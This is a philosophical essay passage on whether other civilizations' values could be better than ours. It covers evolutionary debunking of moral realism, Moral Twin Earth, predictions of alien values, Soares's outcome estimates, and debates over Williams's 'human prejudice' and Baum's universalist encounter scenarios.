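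A realist has to say how these pressures relate to the moral truth. If they are unrelated to it, relying on our moral judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would need remarkable luck to reach the truth, so most of our moral judgements are probably wrong. Street argues that reflection wouldn't solve this problem, because when we reflect, we can only test some of our moral judgements against others, together with ordinary facts. If these pressures have distorted all our moral judgements, that includes the ones we would use to correct the rest.

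Alternatively, natural selection may have favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and says we should judge it as a scientific hypothesis. It competes with the *adaptive link account*, according to which moral judgements spread because they got our ancestors to behave in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

Street thinks that the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths. It also explains more clearly why the judgements were useful. A predator can eat an animal that fails to notice it, but failing to notice a moral truth poses no such physical danger. The adaptive link account also explains moral tendencies that many of us now reject, such as giving less weight to outsiders. The tracking account can hardly explain that tendency by saying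 that outsiders really do matter less.

Street rejects realism about value and holds that value comes from the attitudes of creatures that value things. The match between what is good and what evolution led us to want is then no longer a puzzling coincidence. If she is right, each civilization has its own starting attitudes and its own standards for what counts as a mistake.

Street thinks any good causal explanation of our values raises this problem, not just an evolutionary one, so a civilization that redesigned its own minds would face it too. Realists therefore cannot assume that older civilizations have escaped distorting influences. If those influences are similar across civilizations, for instance because all life evolves by natural selection, the civilizations may even share the same biases.

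### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account directly. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the account are flawed, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

Others suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence. Natural selection didn't favour our ancestors for their skill at astrophysics, but general intelligence eventually let us do it. If moral knowledge works the same way, any civilization clever enough to cross space might have it. Street answers that the ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be sophisticated and specialized, like an eye, and such abilities don't appear by accident. This seems hasty, because general reasoning has taken us a long way in mathematics. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs and astronomers can check their theories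 with telescopes, and it is much less clear how anyone could check moral claims.

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it doesn't mind it. If it can, a drug might make a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, and it is hard to believe that the sensation would still give the patient a reason to stop it. If it can't, the badness of pain depends on how the sufferer reacts to it, so it is not independent of attitudes.

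A realist could accept that the badness of pain depends on a felt reaction and still hold that it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about value. This would give civilizations some common ground, since every creature in pain would have a reason to stop its own pain. But it wouldn't show that anyone has a reason to care about others' pain, and most decisions made by a civilization that controls a galaxy would affect others.

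Another reply is that our moral beliefs can be reliable even though selection didn't track moral truth. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, calls this the "third factor" approach and attributes versions of it to David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and Knut Skarsaune. Selection made us think that pain is bad because creatures that enjoyed injuries would have died young. If pain is bad, selection has led us to a true belief anyway. This reasoning seems circular, but its defenders answer that we also can't show perception or mathematics to be reliable without relying on some perceptual or mathematical beliefs.

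Even if the defenders are right, this reply doesn't help us choose between civilizations, because each can use it. The library builders could assume that knowledge matters most, observe that selection made their ancestors curious, and conclude that they had been lucky too.

### Does impartiality survive?

Evolutionary explanations might discredit some moral beliefs but not others. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it equally rational to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's, and he never found a way to decide between them when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that this conflict can be resolved in favour of impartiality. They think evolution can explain why we favour ourselves and our kin, but not why anyone believes in *universal benevolence*, the principle that one individual's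 good matters as much as any other's. They attribute this belief to a general capacity for reason.

If they are right, alien civilizations could discover universalist ethics by reasoning. We could then fault any civilization that gave extra weight to its own members, and the library builders could fault us for the same thing.

Kahane objects that universal benevolence is empty until we add an account of what is good for individuals. The obvious addition is that suffering is bad for them. But evolution explains this belief at least as easily as it explains favouring one's family. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, we must give up the belief that suffering is bad along with the belief that we may favour our families. Any argument that saves the first belief can probably be used to save the second.

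De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being, it puts none of them at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to cult followers who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they believe he is great only because someone brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great rather than resume their disagreement.

Kahane adds that some unusual theories of well-being might survive the debunking, such as the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. It is hard to see how believing this would have helped anyone have more children. The library builders might believe something fairly similar. Anyone who discards every value that evolution can explain may therefore have to conclude that the library builders should have the galaxy. Most of us would probably doubt the method before accepting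 that conclusion.

Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that universal benevolence is as open to debunking as self-interest is. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with an article by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, is more sceptical of their argument, partly because of disagreement between people who are equally well placed to judge. An alien civilization that understood universal benevolence and rejected it would add to this disagreement.

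### Moral Twin Earth

Before we compare our answers with an alien civilization's, we need to know that we are answering the same question. Suppose we translate one of the library builders' words as "good", then discover that they apply it to whatever increases knowledge, while we apply ours mostly to whatever makes lives go well. They could be mistaken about what is good, or the translation could be wrong.

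Some realists think that goodness is a natural property, just as water is H₂O. On one popular theory, "water" refers to whatever substance causes us to use the word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a different substance that looks exactly like water. People there mean their own substance when they say "water", so they aren't disagreeing with us when they call it that.

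In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied this thought experiment to ethics. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" just as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame each other. Suppose our use of these words tracks which actions have the best consequences, while theirs tracks certain duties, because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do. If moral words worked like "water", the two peoples would mean different things by "right" and so wouldn't be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think it is much more natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is right.

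If so, two civilizations can share a moral concept without applying it to the same things, as long as it guides their decisions in the same way. We could therefore check the translation by watching how the library builders use their word. If they feel no motivation to pursue things they call "good" and never criticize anyone for ignoring them, the word probably means something like "informative". If they use it when raising children, punishing crimes and deciding what to do with galaxies, it is their word for good.

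Street considers two communities that each define "good" by what their own attitudes pick out. Each can truthfully say that its use of the word is correct, and neither can accuse the other of a mistake. She doesn't count this as realism. A genuine realist has to say that the communities mean the same thing and that some standard independent of both determines who is right. But then the realist has to explain how either community could know that standard, which raises the dilemma again.

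Moral Twin Earth is therefore a problem for one theory of what moral words mean, but it doesn't prove that there are moral truths for the two peoples to disagree about. Lenman points out that we can disagree about whether an art gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without expecting rational argument to lead us to agree. Earth's descendants and the library builders could disagree about the galaxy in the same way. Even if their moral words meant entirely different things, they would still want to use the same stars for different purposes.

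### Recognizing better values

How often another civilization agrees with us is a poor test of whether its values are better than ours. Suppose we are right about 60% of yes-or-no moral questions. A civilization that was right about all of them would agree with us 60% of the time, and one that answered at random would agree with us 50% of the time. A civilization that gave all the same answers as us, including the wrong ones, would agree with us every time. The test would therefore rank a civilization with our mistakes above one that was always right, and would barely distinguish the one that was always right from the one that guessed.

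Restricting the test to questions we feel certain about may not help, because the Daleks feel certain too. Lenman imagines that we find the moral truth written in the sky, and that it is to behave like Daleks. He thinks we would lose interest in the writing, and concludes that morality never got its authority from such a source. A realist can reply that we would have good reason to doubt that the writing was the moral truth. This is sensible, but it means that we would reject any moral truth far enough from what we already believe.

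Anti-realists face a different difficulty. If better values are the ones we would hold after reflection, we don't need access to an independent truth, but we haven't done that reflection yet, so we can't easily check whether the aliens' values match its result. Careful thought by the aliens wouldn't guarantee a match. Street imagines an alien investigator with entirely different values from ours who becomes an anti-realist for exactly the reasons she did. She and the alien would agree completely about what value is but could still want different things.

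We can recognize some improvements in values, at least when they start from values we already hold. Srinivasan mentions liberalism's change from supporting empire to opposing it, which people on both sides presumably had reason to see as progress. Aliens could show us that two of our principles conflict, or that creatures we had ignored can suffer, and we could check either claim without trusting them.

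Aliens whose values start far from ours are much harder to judge. Srinivasan also considers Martians with a coherent ethics that routinely requires them to sacrifice one individual for many. They might have understood something we are too squeamish to accept, or they might just care less about individuals than we do. We couldn't tell which from the coherence of their ethics, and they reject the principles we would use to judge their arguments.

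## What values other civilizations probably have

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so forecasts of what aliens value have to start with the processes that would shape them. Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that predicting alien values is no harder than modeling how aliens spread, but knew of nobody working on it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Riché's introduction to the series that estimates the recovered share, still describes the comparison between civilizations as almost unstudied.

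A species gets its first values from evolution. Competition within and between civilizations then affects which values spread, and machines may replace the species before it leaves its home planet.

### Pressures on any social species

Pain and pleasure are probably the most likely common ground between humans and aliens. Riché expects creatures elsewhere to enjoy rich food, safety and protecting their young, and to suffer from hunger, injury and isolation, because such feelings would have helped their ancestors reproduce.

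Cooperation has a more general explanation. In 2006 the biologist Martin Nowak described five ways natural selection can favor helping others at a cost to oneself. Creatures may help relatives, who share many of their genes. They may help partners who return the favor, or earn a reputation for helping that leads others to help them. They may live in clusters where helpers mostly meet other helpers. Groups of helpers may also outcompete groups of cheats.

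Returning favors benefits a creature, whatever it is made of, if it is likely enough to meet the same partner again. Suppose that each time one creature helps another, the helper loses *c* and the other gains *b*, and that after each meeting the two will meet again with probability *w*. Two partners who keep helping each other gain *b* − *c* each per meeting, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. A cheat gains *b* once, and then its partner stops helping. So helping is better than cheating if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. If the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, the chance of meeting again only has to be above one third.

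In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) traces much of human morality to the same source. Anger makes us punish cheats, and envy makes us resist anyone becoming too powerful for the rest to restrain. Societies then turn these drives into ideals such as duty, honor and justice, and teach them to each generation. Millidge is mainly interested in societies of competing AIs, but the argument should apply to any agents who have roughly equal power, remember one another, can communicate, and gain more by trading than by fighting. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* likewise suggests that we might share truth-telling and justice with aliens.

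These pressures explain decent behavior towards those who can return a favor or retaliate, but not why anyone would care about a creature too weak to do either. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher who set out his views with Rob Bensinger in 2022, thinks humans came to care so widely because of an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, were not clever enough to calculate what each kind act would gain them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. A species that was cleverer or developed more slowly might care only about its kin and allies. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly.

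Even a reliable partner might not care about us. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of Millidge's talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, objects that purely strategic cooperation is not real friendship. The reader adds that a capable enough agent needs no built-in curiosity or love of play, because it can work out when exploring would be useful. Millidge similarly accepts that a moral rule like "Thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut for creatures that can't calculate every time whether theft would benefit them, and that agents with enough computing power might not need it. What we know about the evolution of cooperation is therefore a better guide to how aliens would treat an equal than to what they would do with an empty galaxy.

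### Traits that look accidental

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that our kind of intelligence evolved recently and that evolution doesn't tend to repeat it. Octopuses have dextrous limbs but never developed technology like ours. He thinks dolphins and octopuses have no radio telescopes because they don't need them, and that this doesn't show that they lack intelligence.

Human-like technology could be very rare among living species and still be universal among space-faring civilizations. Its rarity therefore matters less for our forecast, because only aliens who build advanced machines can take over a galaxy. But Lineweaver's argument gives us reason to doubt that those civilizations developed technology for the same reasons we did.

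Consciousness may be another accident. Soares gives odds of two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, and about a one in four chance that his assumptions contain a huge mistake. To show that something can achieve a goal without experiencing anything, he imagines a machine that performs random actions and then resets time unless the universe has filled with paperclips. The only history left would be one in which the machine had overcome every obstacle, so it would seem ruthlessly purposeful even though it had no thoughts.

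Such a machine is impossible, and the example doesn't tell us how often evolved animals that learn and plan do so without experience. Soares also warns against relying on empathy. Suppose people silently said "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and this inner remark was what mattered morally. Dogs sneeze for the same reasons we do, but a dog's sneeze wouldn't show that it had made the remark. Similarly, an alien that flinches from fire might lack whatever makes pain bad for us. But if Riché is right that pain evolved because it helps animals survive, we should expect pain to be fairly common.

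Soares expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious aliens, whose goals are more likely to involve conscious experiences.

### Who shapes a space-faring civilization

Some members of a civilization have far more influence than others over what it does in space. Riché defines a civilization's *shapers* as the smallest group whose characteristics would give us 80% of the predictive power we would get from studying everyone. On Earth, these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand. Riché also weights civilizations by the resources they will take, so those that arise late or rarely hardly count.

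According to Riché, the shapers emerge from a series of races in which the winner takes almost everything. The first is between kinds of chemistry. Whichever produces space-faring civilizations fastest should produce far more of them, and Riché expects this to be life based on carbon and water. Planets must be large enough to hold an atmosphere, but not so large that the atmosphere blocks the light or gravity prevents large animals from evolving. The winning species is probably social and large-brained, with limbs that can grasp. Regions, states and companies then compete, and finally individuals do. Riché expects the winning individuals to be ambitious, technically minded and often from privileged backgrounds. Meanwhile, wars, climate disasters and engineered plagues eliminate some of the civilizations that cooperate badly.

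Riché argues for the *civilization-similarity hypothesis* that Earth's civilization and others would produce about the same expected value from each unit of resources. Riché does not claim that aliens will share our moral values and leaves arguments against similarity for later work.

One such argument is that the races narrow the range of abilities much more than the range of aims. The library builders could win every race and still want libraries. The later races are also modeled closely on recent human history. We can't agree on why the Industrial Revolution happened, so it is hard to say which of its features would recur elsewhere. Riché's case is stronger for the filters, because surviving dangerous technology probably requires some ability to cooperate.

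### Does expansion favor greed?

Selection continues once civilizations start to spread. Buhler thinks simple reasoning can significantly narrow the range of values we should expect in expanding civilizations. A civilization with *resource-satiable values*, which it can almost fully meet with a small part of the available resources, has little reason to leave home. Speed also matters, since the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of its speed. The aliens who control most of the universe will therefore tend to be those who wanted a lot of resources and expanded quickly.

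A civilization could want a lot of space for good purposes. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategies work for others. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two need to differ only in what they finally build.

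Both might still waste resources by racing each other. Carlsmith considers this the easier problem, because both sides would prefer to go slower and so have a reason to make an agreement.

The harder problem is what he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, couldn't copy this strategy without giving up what they wanted. They also couldn't negotiate a slower race, because the locusts like burning galaxies.

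How much the extra speed helps depends on where the locusts start. If they and a kinder civilization set out at the same time from distant galaxies, the locusts cover about 50.2% of the distance between them before they meet, so they gain almost nothing. If the two groups start from the same planet, the locusts get everywhere first. Near light speed, travelling 1% faster over ten billion light years means arriving about a hundred million years earlier. Locusts are therefore much more dangerous as a faction within a civilization than as a distant rival. If an alien civilization failed to restrain such a faction, the locusts might be the ones who reach us.

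This calculation leaves out fighting. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Carlsmith's talk thinks it about 80% likely that space warfare favors defenders, and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. He lists other ways good values could be a handicap. A scrupulous civilization might refuse to lie, or to use efficient methods that cause suffering, and it might have frail biological people to protect.

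Millidge doubts that competition reduces everything to pure growth. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no one species has wiped out the rest. Every organism has limited energy, so improving at one thing usually means getting worse at another. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it, which reduces its advantage.

However, diversity would not reassure someone worried about locust-like civilizations if all the different organisms simply reproduce. Millidge's argument for cooperative values requires agents to deal with each other repeatedly. Agents in a settled region could do this, but at the edge of an expanding civilization, whoever reaches a galaxy first may keep it, and messages between colonies can take millions of years. We might therefore expect the greediest values at the frontier and more recognizable ones behind it,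 provided that the first colonists don't use up everything they reach.

### When machines replace their makers

If a species loses control to its own machines, its evolved values may never spread. Soares makes what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species lose control this way. He doesn't put the figure higher because he suspects that many species are smarter or better coordinated than humans are by the time they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for example, wouldn't have to rush to build such machines.

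Soares expects machines built with methods like today's to be less like us than evolved aliens are. Evolution selects for reproductive success over many generations in every species, and may often impose similar constraints, such as a compact genome and life in societies. Developers instead train a machine on whatever makes it capable soonest. Soares is about 90% confident that among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent machines, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

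A species can hand over its work to machines without giving up its values. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parent's love determines what the work is for. Similarly, aliens might let machines build their ships and fight their wars but still use the galaxies according to their own values.

Millidge adds that machines trained on a culture's writings can learn its moral ideals, since the writings discuss them at length. This makes some of those ideals more likely to survive, although a machine could understand an ideal without adopting it.

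Machines might also remove the conditions that made evolved values useful. Millidge suggests that machines able to read one another's minds might cooperate extremely well and have no need for values that exist to prevent cheating. Agents that could merge might combine their goals instead of trading. An alien civilization could then remain peaceful and productive long after its members stopped feeling anything like loyalty.

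### Is value complex, or just human?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that human value is complex, meaning it has many parts that don't reduce to a single principle, and fragile, meaning that omitting just one of those parts could destroy most of the value of the future. One of his examples is boredom. A civilization that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He has also imagined a species whose passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree that nothing is more important.

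Whether value is fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and we score each from 0 to 1. A civilization that gets nine completely right and omits the tenth achieves 90% of the possible value if we average the scores, but none if we multiply them. One that scores 0.8 on every part achieves 80% if we average and about 11% if we multiply.

Our intuitions don't clearly favor either adding the parts of value together or multiplying them. A life full of love but without music still seems worth a great deal, which suggests that at least some parts add. But many people would think that nothing could make up for a lack of consciousness in a future, so other parts seem to multiply.

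Another objection is that "complex" may just mean "similar to human values", which would make it trivially true that alien values are unlikely to be complex. If the word means something broader, the claim is hard to test, because we might not recognize an unfamiliar kind of complexity. The library builders, for example, might distinguish as many kinds of excellence in a proof as we do in a novel.

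The philosopher Peter Wolfendale gives a reason to expect some complexity in any mind that can set its own highest aims. Such a mind has to pursue ends it can't fully specify in advance, and refine them as it goes. It could do this without caring about love or beauty. Carlsmith has asked whether a world of locusts might contain cooperation, a concern for truth and perhaps some appreciation of beauty. But complexity alone doesn't make values good by our standards, since a culture could develop elaborate forms of cruelty.

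### Soares's estimates

Soares and Bensinger sort possible futures into seven categories. Soares roughly estimates that if humans somehow never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that aliens would eventually take over, a 30% chance that machines built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. He also gives separate odds for the case in which humans keep control, so we can subtract these from the total to estimate his odds for the other cases. The last column below is approximate because the published totals are rounded.

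| Outcome | Meaning | Humans keep control | Aliens or their machines take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | under 1% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as filling space with glorious human civilizations | 68% | 2% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling space with fairly happy present-day lives | 3% | 26% |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than empty space, with plenty of experience | 7% | 17% |
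| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than empty space, with little or no experience | 7% | 51% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% | about 0% |

Machines account for three eighths of the cases in the last column. If nearly all of these machines produce unconscious futures, evolved aliens would have about a 40% chance of producing a "pretty good" future and about a 20% chance of producing an unconscious one.

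Soares therefore expects a future controlled by aliens to be better than an empty universe. But he suspects it would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one controlled by humans, even if the aliens had superintelligence and the humans didn't. The percentages alone don't support this, because they don't measure how much better a utopia is than a "pretty good" future. The size of the gap depends on his belief that the best futures must meet many specific demands, which another species is unlikely to share. Someone who doubts that value is fragile in this way should expect a smaller gap.

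He also expects far more aliens to be what he calls brethren, with strange but wonderful goals, than to fill galaxies with something worthless. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is unconscious but would still fascinate us. He leaves open whether the civilization of such aliens would have any value if nobody experienced it.

Soares says he gave all these figures off the cuff, without a model. They are mainly useful for showing which of his assumptions matter most.

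### Is Earth an average draw?

Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity. If we know nothing that distinguishes Earth's civilization from others, we should assume that its future will be about as valuable as theirs. Finding that humans are somewhat unusual wouldn't change that assumption much, because we know little about how a species' present traits affect what its descendants will do. Suppose we learned that humans were two standard deviations more cooperative than the average civilization. If the correlation between cooperativeness and the value of a civilization's future is 0.1, we should expect our future to be only 0.2 standard deviations better than average.

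The main problem with the argument that a typical civilization has no reason to prefer its own future is that it treats value like height, which we can measure without first deciding whose standard to use. If a hundred civilizations each gave their own future 100 points and the others' futures an average of 10, none of them would be unusual, but each would have good reason, by its own standard, to prefer its own.

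The same applies to the values we would hold after long reflection. We would start reflecting with attitudes we share with other humans, so we should expect our reflective selves to prefer a future based on human values to one based on a random alien's. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that space colonization by other agents seems worse than colonization by humans, whether or not human colonization would be good.

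A moral realist can resist this reply. If moral realism is true, the hundred civilizations are all trying to estimate the same quantity, and ours has no special claim to get it right. Riché is also writing for universalists, whose standard doesn't favor humans, so they can't assume that humans will score well by it.

But the universalists on Earth are human, and they learned their standard from other humans. They know that Earth produces at least some people who share it, and they don't know this about any other planet. This is a reason to favor Earth's future, though perhaps a weak one. Most humans aren't universalists, and if the ambitious winners Riché describes shape Earth's future, a universalist might have little more in common with them than with their alien counterparts.

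## Whether to side with humanity or yield to those who would do better

Suppose we learned that the library builders would make better use of the galaxy, by a standard we accept. A universalist would want to step aside. Many other people would feel that humans should still stand by humans, and Bernard Williams thought they need not be confused or bigoted to feel this way.

### Williams on the human prejudice

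Bernard Williams (2006) begins *The Human Prejudice* by denying that human beings have any importance to the universe as a whole. Renaissance writers usually assumed that we have a great deal. Bertrand Russell wrote mournfully about how tiny the Earth is, as if we had failed a test of cosmic importance. Williams thinks Russell made the same mistake as the Renaissance writers, because there is no cosmic point of view and therefore no such test.

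Humans are still important from our own point of view. Someone can rescue a child before a dog because they care more about the child, without believing that children are objectively more important. It is not surprising that humans care especially about other humans.

Critics reply that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". They call this bias *speciesism*, a term that the animal rights advocate Richard Ryder coined and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized. Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* gives Singer's definition of it as a bias in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species.

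Williams answers that we can't improve on "she's one of us" by looking for a deeper reason. It isn't obvious why having language, science and culture should entitle us to anything. The evolution of insects is at least as spectacular. If we say that a world with culture is simply better, we are appealing to cosmic importance again, and if we say that we care about culture, we have only named another thing that humans happen to care about.

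He thinks the same problem faces philosophers who want to replace "human" with "person", meaning a self-aware being that understands itself as existing over time. The universe doesn't favor self-awareness either. And in practice we don't check for it. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking anything else about them.

### The benevolent managers

Williams ends his essay by imagining several kinds of alien visitor because aliens, unlike any animal on Earth, could argue with us about how we treat them.

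Hostile visitors are an easy case. If they wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate whether they had the right to. We would defend ourselves, as we would against a tiger. It would be harder to decide how to respond to visitors who were kind but unforgettably disgusting, and wanted to live very close to us and make the world more like themselves.

In Williams's hardest case, the alien visitors are good-looking, reasonable and extremely benevolent. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable. So they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams expects that humans would split into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters would campaign under a slogan like "Stand up for human beings".

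Williams thinks this slogan would be an ethical appeal. Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to one's people, which is an ethical concept even though "Basque" isn't. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species in the same way. He says we already have this concept and use it whenever we help people just because they are human. We rarely spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in an argument with us.

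The collaborators, however, would appeal to principles they share with the aliens. Williams asks how far those principles might take them if the aliens decided that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't claim that the aliens would be right, but he can't see how collaborators who hesitated could be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left would be which side you are on.

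This makes collaboration look alarming, but it doesn't show that the collaborators are wrong. The library builders can be loyal to their own species too, so loyalty gives each side a reason to want the galaxy for itself. It wouldn't help a neutral third civilization decide who should get it. Williams wouldn't count this as a failure, since he thinks there is no neutral answer.

### The comparison with racism

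Singer replied to Williams in 2009, and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu in 2010. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) quotes both replies at length and defends Williams against them. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends him, and Patrone considers Savulescu's attack the most thorough.

Singer answers the final question, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there were no other way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, he says, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. Savulescu similarly suggests that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line.

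Both compare the human prejudice to racism. Williams had pointed out that racists who have to justify themselves usually invent facts about other people's intelligence or character, whereas people who favor humans seldom offer any further justification. Savulescu objects that this could easily have been otherwise. A racist might say "because he's white" and stop there, and someone who favors humans might claim that only humans have souls.

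Grau thinks Savulescu has misread Williams, who was describing how these prejudices work and admitted that the difference doesn't prove ours is innocent. This seems right as a reading of the essay, but it doesn't answer the comparison with racism, because we would still condemn a racist who offered no excuses.

Williams has a better reply, which is that women and people of colour can speak for themselves, so a white man who asks only how "we" should treat "them" has already wronged them. With animals, that is the only question anyone could ask. This distinguishes speciesism from racism on Earth, but it doesn't apply to the library builders, who can also speak for themselves. The comparison with racism is therefore strongest in the case that matters for the galaxy.

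Williams also observes that many people approve of group loyalty in weak groups but distrust it in dominant ones. If they are right, whether we may side with humanity depends partly on who is stronger. Humans resisting the benevolent managers would resemble a minority defending its culture, but Earth's descendants would resemble an empire if they used the same slogan while driving a weaker civilization out of its galaxy.

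### What else the critics get right

Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of our neighbours are made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau replies that Williams meant the idea of humankind that people had long before they knew about genes, not the biologist's concept of a species. On Grau's reading, the silicon neighbours would count as part of humankind in that older sense.

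He supports this with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who points out that we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse is neither conscious nor rational. So we seem to value humanity in ways that go beyond valuing minds. Diamond defends a view similar to his and thinks that critics such as Singer have misunderstood Williams's essay. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that how we may treat a creature depends on its own characteristics. He admits that his view has trouble justifying our funeral customs, but asks whether this is a reason to doubt the view or the customs.

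Grau's defence works, but it makes loyalty to humanity a less certain guide to the distant future. If the silicon neighbours count as human because they share our lives, then we are loyal to a way of life rather than a line of descent. After a hundred million years in space, Earth's descendants might have less in common with us than some aliens do. Loyalty to humanity would then give us little reason to prefer our descendants.

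Savulescu is more convincing when he says that one can believe pain is bad without believing in a cosmic order. A moral realist doesn't have to think the universe has a point of view or cares about anyone. Williams would still deny that people have reasons unconnected to anything that could motivate them. Grau adds that even if such reasons exist, they might include a reason for humans to favor humans, so proving moral realism wouldn't settle the argument about loyalty.

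They also disagree about the *ideal observer*, an imaginary being who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Many utilitarians use this observer to correct our biases. Williams thinks that taking on so much suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet, along with any others like it.

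Singer and Savulescu both answer that this would follow only if the observer ignored happiness, which neither of them does. Grau says that they have missed the point, because an observer who felt everyone's agony would get little consolation from everyone's joy. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

Singer and Savulescu seem to have the better argument here. A health minister can compare two vaccination programmes without feeling every fever they would prevent, and a utilitarian can compare two uses of a galaxy in the same way. Williams is still right that nobody could stay sane while caring equally about all suffering. That limits what we can expect of human beings, but we can't infer from it which civilization would use the galaxy better.

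### When universalists meet

In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (2010), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, considers what would happen if one or both civilizations in an encounter held a universalist ethics. He thinks the outcome depends on whether they need the same resources, whether they value the same things, how efficiently each produces what it values, and whether one can destroy the other. The civilizations could fight, ignore each other, cooperate, or race to commit suicide first, or one could sacrifice itself.

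It is fairly easy to work out which circumstances would lead to each outcome:

| Circumstances | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| They need different resources | They ignore each other |
| Each helps the other to produce what both value | They cooperate |
| They need the same resources and value the same thing, but one produces more of it | The less efficient one gives way, or the other removes it |
| They need the same resources and value different things, and each is better at producing what it values | They fight |
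| They need the same resources and value different things, and each is better at producing what the *other* values | Each tries to give way first |

A universalist civilization might be very dangerous. In *The Ethics of Outer Space* (2016), Baum points out that most people who weigh pleasure equally across species would still save a human before a chicken, because the human probably has more pleasure to lose. Aliens might destroy humanity for the same reason. If they valued flourishing ecosystems instead, they might remove us to restore Earth's ecosystems. If they valued lifeless places, they might remove those too.

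Aliens who cared only about themselves might be safer neighbours. They might not think us worth the trip, or they might enjoy watching us the way we enjoy watching zoo animals. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complain that many discussions of contact assume a single scenario that reflects the author's hopes and fears.

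Yielding to aliens can be just as drastic. If humanity valued good experiences and learned that some aliens could have far better ones, it might destroy itself to leave them more room.

Humans and aliens could end up in a race to commit suicide if each side would serve the other's values better than its own. Suppose that humans care only about good experiences and the aliens care only about ecosystems. Suppose also that a galaxy full of humans would contain one unit of good experience and three units of flourishing ecosystem, while a galaxy full of aliens would contain three units of good experience and one of ecosystem. Each side would then prefer the other to have the galaxy. Whichever side disappears first gets three units of what it wants, and the survivor gets one. If both disappear, neither gets anything. They would do better to share the galaxy equally, since each would then get two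 units and nobody would have to die.

Baum admits that the race sounds absurd, but says it is just a case of sacrifice for the greater good. He is a universalist because the species anyone is born into is an arbitrary coincidence, so we are probably biased if we favor our own. Williams's defenders could answer that who our parents are is also a coincidence, yet it isn't a mistake to love them. Baum could accept this and still doubt that love is a good basis for deciding how to allocate galaxies.

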